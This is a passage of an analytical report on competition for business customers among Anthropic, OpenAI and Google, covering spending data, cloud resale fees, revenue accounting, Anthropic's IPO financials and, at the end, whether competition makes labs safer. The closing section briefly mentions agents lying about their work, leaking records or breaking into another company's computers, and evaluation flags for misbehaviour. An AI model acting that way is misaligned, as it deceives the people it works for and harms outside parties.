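At the start of 2026, 16% of Ramp's customers paid both labs, twice the share of a year earlier. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, offered two explanations: different teams wanted different tools, or companies were trying Anthropic and would eventually pick a winner. Ramp's later figures favour the first. In October, 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. The overlap must therefore have been at least:

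44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

So far, companies are adding suppliers faster than they are dropping them.

In February, about 82% of Anthropic's customers also paid for OpenAI. Ramp's figures at the time imply that about 45% of OpenAI's users also paid for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* apparently got the overlap backwards, reporting that about 79% of OpenAI's users paid for Anthropic.

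### Who has the largest share?

Two surveys by investors ranked different developers first. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first, and Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). The venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI first, and it is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it measures | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
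| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at firms building AI applications | Use in working products | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | Invests in Anthropic |
| a16z, around the start of 2026 | 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue | Spending on models | OpenAI about 56% | Invests in OpenAI |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | About 120,000 companies | Spending on OpenAI and Anthropic only | Roughly even | Sells access to many labs' models |
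| Ramp, October 2026 | Ramp's business customers, mostly American | Whether a firm paid | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Sells payment cards and expense software |

The two surveys could differ without either investor falsifying anything. Menlo asked people who build with AI about usage, while a16z asked executives at large companies about spending, and the surveys were several months apart. Still, each investor chose whom to ask and what to measure, so its survey is weak evidence for ranking a company it partly owns.

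Ramp has payment records, which are better evidence than executives' estimates, but its customers are disproportionately technology firms with venture capital. Its index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, even though 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's figure is especially low, at 4.5% in January, compared with 20% in Menlo's survey. One likely reason is that many companies pay for Gemini as part of a larger Google bill.

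Revenue is a better guide to which lab sells more to businesses than the labs' own customer counts, since OpenAI's two million businesses and Anthropic's 11,900 large accounts measure different things. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, with a large part of OpenAI's revenue coming from consumers. Anthropic's figure includes the cut kept by cloud providers, which handled about 48% of its sales in the first nine months of the year. If they kept a fifth of those sales, Anthropic would still have had more than $15 billion for the quarter. It was therefore almost certainly ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses, though OpenAI was growing slightly faster among Ramp's customers by October.

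## Who stands between the lab and its customers?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and about half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through them. For years Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models, but OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company. Both labs also place engineers inside their customers' businesses, often with consultancies and investment firms as partners.

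### Buying through a cloud

Suppose an insurer keeps its claims records on Amazon's cloud and wants Claude to read them. It could open an account with Anthropic or turn on Claude in its existing Amazon account. If it uses its Amazon account, the model runs on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon bills the insurer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic still sets the price and has its own contract with the insurer, Reuters reported.

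Buying directly doesn't necessarily keep Amazon out, because Anthropic rents Amazon's data centres to run Claude.

A second company also makes it harder to know who sees the insurer's data. The company that runs the computers processes the prompts, at least while the model is answering. Whether the lab also gets a copy depends on the service and the contract, so the insurer has to check both companies' data rules. The cloud provider learns about the lab's business too. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms.

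Buyers accept this partly because a large company may spend months vetting a new supplier, and Amazon has already been approved. The insurer can also keep using the logins, access rules and activity logs that its security staff know.

Money is another reason to buy through a cloud provider. Many companies promise a provider a minimum amount of spending in return for a discount. If the insurer has promised Amazon $10 million this year and is on course to use only $9 million, it will owe the last million anyway. If the contract counts spending on Claude toward the minimum, the first million dollars of Claude costs the insurer nothing extra.

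The lack of this route has been a problem for OpenAI. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses where they already were, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars*.

### What the cloud providers charge

Anthropic made about $2.16 billion in sales through Amazon and Google in 2025. That was 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies roughly $351 million in fees on those sales, or about 16 cents per dollar.

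Anthropic also has to wait for its cash if the cloud providers pay late. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and it was relying on its partners to collect 60% of that.

The fee seems to have risen sharply in 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and 48% of it, or about $7.8 billion, came through the three clouds. Its fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier:

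$2.7 billion ÷ $7.8 billion = 35%

The true rate may be lower, because channel partners include some firms other than the clouds. But the clouds' rate could have stayed at 16% only if those other firms received more than half of the increase.

### Gross and net revenue

Accountants call Anthropic's method of counting cloud sales at full price gross booking. OpenAI's method, which leaves out the cloud's share, is net booking. With a $100 sale and a $16 fee, the two look like this:

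| | Booked gross | Booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Lab reports as revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Lab reports as a fee expense | $16 | $0 |
| Lab keeps, before other costs | $84 | $84 |

The lab ends up with the same money either way, but gross booking makes it look larger and can make it look more profitable. Suppose running the model for this customer costs $40. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is then 60% in the first column and 52% in the second. The first figure is higher because Anthropic records the fee as a sales and marketing expense, which gross margin excludes.

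On a net basis, Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $4.24 billion, 8% less than $4.59 billion. For the first half of 2026, subtracting the $2.7 billion would lower revenue by about a sixth.

American accounting rules allow both methods, as Patience (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The choice depends on which company is the "principal", which provides the service, and which is only an agent arranging the sale. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

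The Azure deal made the gap between the labs wider than it appears in the table. Microsoft kept most of the money from sales of OpenAI models on Azure, so $100 spent there added only $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while $100 spent on Claude through a cloud provider added $100 to Anthropic's. Some of that difference is real, since Anthropic kept about $84 of its sale and OpenAI kept $20.

OpenAI has attacked Anthropic over this. In her memo, Dresser argued that Anthropic's run rate, then $30 billion, was inflated by about $8 billion. Subtracting that would have put Anthropic at about $22 billion, behind OpenAI, which claimed $24–25 billion. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had made the same complaint to investors. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice as the principal in these sales.

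Anthropic's later disclosures suggest that the $8 billion correction was too large. If 48% of the $30 billion came through cloud providers, they would have to have kept 56% of those sales for the correction to be that large. At the 35% rate, it would be about $5 billion. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) also gives a figure of up to $8 billion, but for how much OpenAI would add to its own run rate by counting gross.

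By the third quarter Anthropic was far enough ahead that even a 35% fee would not have changed the order.

Investors can still get the comparison badly wrong. In October, OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be about $50 billion, not the $70 billion some investors had expected. They had applied Anthropic's method of calculating revenue to OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell after the news.

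### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive partner, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The two companies have since loosened the arrangement in stages.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure cloud would remain the only one offering OpenAI's models through an API until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI can match people at most kinds of work. Any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI would need confirmation from a panel of independent experts. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, it gained some freedoms, including the right to offer products other than its API on any cloud.

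OpenAI soon tested the limits of these terms. In February 2026 it agreed to sell Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, through Amazon. The two companies also planned a "stateful" service, which remembers an agent's earlier work and permissions. Microsoft's exclusive rights covered "stateless" requests, in which the customer sends everything the model needs each time. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed, and that any stateless requests arising from the Amazon deal would run on Azure (OpenAI, 2026).

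Microsoft privately worried that the Amazon plan might break its contract with OpenAI, and the two chief executives negotiated new terms themselves, according to The Information, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds that can offer OpenAI's API | Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | Any, though products normally reach Azure first |
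| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft pays OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI models | Nothing |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20% of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are reportedly capped at $38 billion. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* attributes the figure to a report by The Information that relied on one person and that Reuters could not verify. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. That would take a little under four years at September's rate of $50 billion a year, and less if OpenAI keeps growing.

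Under the new terms, OpenAI gets no share of the money when a business buys its models from Microsoft, so it has a strong reason to send customers elsewhere. If Amazon charged OpenAI the 16% that Anthropic paid in 2025, a $100 sale through Amazon would bring OpenAI $84. OpenAI would owe Microsoft up to $20 of that, since the revenue share has always covered sales through other clouds, leaving at least $64 before the cost of running the model. Microsoft bears that cost when it makes the sale itself.

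### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

The cloud companies also own parts of the labs. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and owns roughly 9% of it. Google has invested about $23 billion and owns at least 6.6%. These stakes bring little formal control because Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners such as these.

Much of the money goes back to the cloud providers. Anthropic has promised to buy about $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft over the next decade. Critics call such arrangements circular. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. If Anthropic spends that investment on Azure, Microsoft can report its own money as cloud revenue.

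But the other $25 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. OpenAI also agreed to spend more with Amazon than Amazon planned to invest in it. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier agreement to use Amazon's cloud. Circular deals can therefore exaggerate demand for a while, but the labs can't keep up payments on this scale unless customers outside the circle buy their products or investors keep giving them money.

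Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026). In the following quarter, OpenAI brought in $10 billion for Microsoft, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose a major customer as well as the value of its shares in OpenAI.

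All three cloud companies also compete with the labs whose models they sell. Google has Gemini, and Microsoft introduced its own frontier models in June 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and that their knowledge of Anthropic's prices could influence how much computing they give it and how hard they sell Claude. If a cloud company did this, Anthropic couldn't respond quickly, because changing suppliers would be slow and expensive.

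A cloud company would also hurt itself by holding back sales of Claude. Google earns a fee on each sale, rent on the computers that run Claude, and a gain on its Anthropic shares if that company grows. It would earn more from a customer who chose Gemini, but a customer who couldn't get Claude from Google might go to Amazon. This makes open sabotage unlikely. Small advantages for Gemini, such as better placement or more attention from salespeople, are more plausible and harder to detect.

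Investors can also put pressure on a lab's release schedule. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for more safety tests and missed a target as a result, it could lose funding as well as sales.

### Engineers, consultancies and investment firms

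Many companies have access to a good model but don't know how to use it in their business. The labs send them "forward deployed engineers", who work at the customer's offices. The engineers first look for the tasks where AI would help most. They then build and test a system that connects the model to the customer's data and tools, according to Techzine's *OpenAI launches Deployment Company to build and deploy AI systems*.

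Drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, Zhao writes in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* that a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months or years. Employees at the Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer helped them rebuild it with extra agents that check the other agents' work, and its accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. BBVA is an investor in OpenAI's deployment business, so it has a reason to praise the result. The tool is also still wrong one time in five, so someone needs to check its work before the bank refuses a loan.

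Both labs set up separate companies for this work in May 2026, and news of the two ventures broke minutes apart, according to Fiegerman and Singh in *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial funding | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Lead investors | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield | Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, with Anthropic |
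| Engineers | Hundreds, after two acquisitions | About 160 |
| First customers | Companies with long-standing ties to OpenAI | Mainly mid-sized companies |

OpenAI owns most of its venture. It bought the consulting firm Tomoro for its first 150 or so engineers and has agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, to add more (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). The figures for Ode come from Parekh (2026), who also summarises the Wall Street Journal and puts each of the three lead partners' contributions at around $300 million.

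The main investors are private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and sell them later. OpenAI's partners have access to more than 2,000 companies and clients. A private equity firm can recommend the same AI supplier to every company it owns, which is much faster than a lab's salespeople approaching them one by one. If the plan works, the firm profits from both the deployment business and the sale of a more efficient company. The firm may also push a company it owns toward a lab that isn't the best choice for it.

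OpenAI may have paid a high price for these introductions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI guaranteed the private equity investors a return of 17.5% a year, although Reuters couldn't confirm this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. On an investment of $3 billion, for example, the guaranteed return would be $525 million a year. If the venture earned less than that, OpenAI would presumably have to cover the difference.

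Consultancies are both competitors and partners of the labs. Anthropic's joint venture competes directly with the largest of them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026). But McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company are partners in OpenAI's venture, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI launches enterprise AI service-focused $4Bn ‘OpenAI Deployment Company’, acquires Tomoro* (2026). OpenAI is also spending $150 million on a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, that help sell and install its products. A business that asks one of these firms which lab to choose should check whether the firm earns money from recommending a particular lab.

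Goldman Sachs has avoided choosing by investing in both ventures. Most customers can't hedge so easily, especially once a lab's own engineers have built the customer's systems around its model.

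## Does selling models to businesses make money?

Anthropic earns much more from businesses that use Claude than it spends running the model for them. It has spent slightly more than the difference on developing new models and running the company. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and lost $1.3 billion on its operations. These figures come from its October prospectus and the amendment it filed on 2 November, which together are the fullest public accounts of any frontier lab.

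### What Anthropic keeps from each dollar

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion running Claude for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its gross margin was therefore:

($16.29 billion − $2.38 billion) ÷ $16.29 billion = 85%

Its other costs more than used up the remaining $13.91 billion:

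| First half of 2026 | Cost | Left over | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | $2.38 billion | $13.91 billion | 85% |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | $3.2 billion | $10.7 billion | 66% |
| Research and development | About $9.7 billion | About $1.0 billion | 6% |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | −$0.69 billion | −4% |

The research figure is an estimate. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from a corporate finance newsletter, calculates that the margin would drop to 55.5% if half of research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, which implies a research total of about $9.7 billion. The last row is the amount needed to reach Anthropic's reported operating loss of $693 million.

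Much of the research money went on computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the half-year, and only 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost Anthropic at most $640 million, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion. If the cost of free users were included in the cost of serving customers, the margin would still be at least 81%.

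The 85% gross margin depends on Anthropic's judgement about how to split computing costs between customers and research. The company runs its computers as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. If it assigned too little of the cost to customers, the true gross margin would be lower, but the operating loss would be the same.

Anthropic's margin has improved very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that it was minus 94% in 2024 and 12% in the first half of 2025, and that Anthropic hoped to reach 77% by 2028. One reason for the improvement is that demand exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had ordered 12 to 18 months ahead, so few of its computers can have been idle. Anthropic warned that its margins may shrink because it expects to receive a lot of new hardware before it has the revenue to pay for it.

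### A profit in spring and a loss in summer

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then went back to a loss in the third.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
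| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The computing figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing, and the first-quarter loss from the half-year loss.

Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing capacity rented on short contracts at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It also recorded about $2 billion for a donation-matching programme, which used no cash that quarter. Without this expense, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

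The short contracts are the more worrying cause because Anthropic expects to use more of them in the near term. Sacra reports that Anthropic's price cuts also lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic's day-to-day business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used over the nine months. Part of the reason is that Anthropic pays employees partly in shares, an expense that doesn't use cash. For the first half, the company also credited the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). A company can't improve its cash flow that way indefinitely, since it has to pay its suppliers eventually.

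### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Of this, $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each, and an investor lends it $100 with the right to take ten shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises to $50, those ten shares are worth $500, and so is the note. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt, so the company records a loss of $400, although it has paid no money. The debt disappears when the investor takes the shares.

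The other shareholders bear a cost, because the company has in effect sold a stake now worth $500 for $100. But that has little to do with whether selling Claude is profitable. Anthropic recorded the loss because its value had risen, and it would record a gain if its value fell. Zvi suggests treating the notes as if they were already shares, which makes sense when the shares are worth far more than the loans.

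Anthropic's net loss reached $104.0 billion over nine months, and the revaluation accounted for $94.3 billion of it. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from how the company accounts for financing agreements with its partners, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

Anthropic's reserves are a useful check on these figures. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion in total from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

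### How much computing has Anthropic promised to buy?

Published totals for the contracts in the October prospectus differ. Tom's Hardware lists seven deals totaling $637 billion, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft and two smaller cloud companies. Its full total rises to $782–807 billion with a supply deal with the chipmaker AMD and Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125–150 billion. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), in the New York Times, gives a total of $807 billion, the top of that range.

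NDTV Profit counts more than $600 billion of existing commitments, or about $750 billion including deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026), a more sceptical analysis, counts $795 billion and treats $516 billion of it as broadly impossible to cancel. The $516 billion matches the total for the seven deals excluding the one with SpaceX, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

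In the November amendment, which supersedes all these tallies, Anthropic puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, including short-term contracts, leases that haven't started and agreements signed after September. Nearly all of it is for computing. The company owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest runs as late as 2045.

Anthropic can afford the first year of its disclosed computing costs. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to receive about $79.4 billion more from its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Chipmakers and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The podcaster Ed Elson predicted computing costs of about $150 billion for next year, according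 to The News' *Anthropic investors may be missing $150bn warning ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed less than half that amount, though its figure excludes any capacity it has yet to order.

The following years are harder. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about:

($447.5 billion − $69.8 billion) ÷ 3.25 years = $116 billion a year

Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. To maintain that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace. It could cover its computing costs with less revenue, but it would have less left for employees, partner fees and other expenses.

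Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold, Hindustan Times reports. Lenders would also suffer. In some deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion.

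### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. At the end of September, it had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to earn. That is less than its third-quarter sales, and about a fifth of what it must pay for computing and other commitments over the next 12 months.

Five customers that Anthropic didn't name brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them would be noticeable but survivable. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers, since the top five brought in 21% of revenue in the third quarter. In 2025, its two largest customers brought in 12% each, according to ITPro.

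Anthropic has started competing with some of its customers, which gives them a reason to leave. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

The customers who stay have been spending much more. Anthropic calculates its net revenue retention of about 900% by taking everyone who paid it in one quarter and comparing their spending with the same quarter a year later. It leaves out subscribers to Pro and Max, its plans for individuals. With only three customers, the calculation might look like this:

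| Customer | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $100,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Law firm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Retailer | $50,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$1,800,000** |

Retention here is 900%, even though one customer left and another spends the same as before. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical customer spends nine times as much. A few companies whose programmers started using Claude Code could account for much of the increase.

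Retention can't stay this high for long. A customer that spends $1 million this year and increases its spending ninefold every year would spend $729 million three years from now. You and Bye make a similar point about the whole industry. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would, by simple extrapolation, match the size of the world economy in about six years. If it grew ninefold every year, it would take about three years.

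The retention figure is also high partly because it is measured from a low starting point. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only about $1.4 billion, and the coding agents that drove its later growth were not yet widely used. The next comparison will start from $17 billion. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would rise 4.7-fold in a year, and retention would probably fall to around half its present level. Such growth would still be extraordinary for a software company, but it is about the rate at which Amodei said a company could go bankrupt if it had planned for tenfold growth.

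### OpenAI and Google

Someone leaked OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

| 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
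| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.76 |

Anthropic's loss includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without it, the company would have lost $1.43 per dollar of revenue. The comparison is rough because OpenAI leaves the cloud providers' share out of its revenue, but both labs were losing far more than a dollar for every dollar they earned. Anthropic came close to breaking even only a few months later, so OpenAI's 2025 losses don't rule out its doing the same.

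In late 2025, OpenAI reportedly expected to lose $47 billion in 2028 and to break even by 2030. Forecasts from that time have proved inaccurate. Anthropic, for example, expected revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026 and passed that in the first half.

It is harder to tell whether Gemini makes money, because Google's cloud revenue also includes storage, ordinary computing and the capacity it rents to Anthropic. Google probably has lower costs than either rival because it runs Gemini on chips it designs itself. It can also fund new models from its advertising profits, so Gemini doesn't need to pay for itself as soon.

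### Does the margin count if the model soon needs replacing?

Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that accounts leaked to Zitron contradict what critics, including Zitron, had said for years, that the labs lost money even on paying customers. Zitron had also written that companies building on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models had no path to profit without huge price increases. Losing money on paying customers would be fatal for the labs, because every new customer would add to the losses. If each customer instead brings in more than it costs to serve, enough growth can eventually cover the cost of training.

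Anthropic's prospectus shows that its customers paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them in the first half of 2026, which settles this part of the dispute, at least for Anthropic. The critics were right about 2024, when serving customers cost more than they paid.

A better objection is that the gross margin leaves out the cost of developing new models, which Anthropic can't avoid. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. Ordinary software companies also leave development out of their gross margins, but they can sell the same product for years. If Anthropic has to develop a new model every few months to keep its customers, then research is as much a cost of serving them as electricity is. OnlyCFO somewhat arbitrarily counts half of the research cost, which gives the 55.5% margin. Counting all of it would leave about 26%, and partner fees and marketing would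 take most of that.

Labs that report losses can argue that their accounts compare the sales of one model with the cost of developing the next. Suppose a lab spends $10 million developing a model, which then earns $20 million after the cost of serving customers, for a profit of $10 million. While that model is on sale, the lab spends $30 million on a successor, so its accounts show a loss of $10 million. If the successor earns $60 million, the investment has paid off. If a rival releases something better and the successor earns only $20 million, the lab has lost $10 million on it and may already have ordered the computers for a third model.

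Profitability depends largely on whether revenue grows faster than the cost of new models. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research spending rose about fivefold and its revenue 14-fold, which supports the optimists' view. In the third quarter, however, its computing costs rose 78% while revenue rose 47%. One quarter is limited evidence, especially since Anthropic was paying extra for short contracts. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that these figures are the first sign that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is approaching a limit. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered.

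Anthropic could save a lot of money by training fewer models, but it would probably lose customers to labs that kept releasing better ones. AI might also make research cheaper. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This saves programmers' time, but most of the research budget goes to computing.

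Advertising is another possible source of income. Klement (2026), in *Can AI labs ever turn a profit?*, doubted that model sales would be enough and expected the labs to turn to ads, as earlier technology companies did. Klement wrote before the public filing and used figures for 2025, when Anthropic's computing bill was much larger than its revenue. Anthropic has also promised to keep Claude free of ads.

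Investors were optimistic on the first day of trading, when Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at around $2 trillion. Analysts were more divided, with Morningstar estimating a fair value of $92 a share and Melius Research setting a two-year target of $155, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

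econjared calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $519 billion a year by 2031 to justify a value of $2 trillion, assuming investors want a 10% annual return. Revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year for five years from the third quarter's pace. It grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone, but Anthropic has not yet made a full-year operating profit.

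## Does competition for business customers make labs safer or less safe?

Competition for business customers gives labs a good reason to fix failures those customers notice, such as an agent that lies about its work. It gives them less reason to prevent harm to anyone else, and it may make such harm more likely by rewarding the lab that releases a product first.

### Why competition could make models safer

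If an insurer's AI agent pays a fraudulent claim or leaks a medical record, the insurer loses money. It will want a more reliable model, and it can switch to another lab if it has no long-term contract. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains the economic theory behind this. Buyers who know how safe each product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it, and a company that expects to deal with the same buyers for years will protect its reputation.

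Labs promote safety as a reason to choose a model. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to act as its developers and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as that model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei is less confident, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He hopes labs will instead compete on safety in a "race to the top".

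In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei gives no example involving customers, so this is better evidence about competition for staff than about competition for sales.

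The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead is a good tradeoff. It may pull other labs toward Anthropic's safety practices, but it also pushes them to build powerful AI faster. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

The two labs that sell the most to businesses also do well in safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its top grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Anthropic first overall. Perhaps customers reward safety, but a lab with high sales can also afford more safety researchers.

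### Harm that isn't on the customer's bill

Suppose a retailer's agent breaks into another company's computers to get data for a report. The retailer receives a good report, and the other company has to clean up the damage. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the sale.

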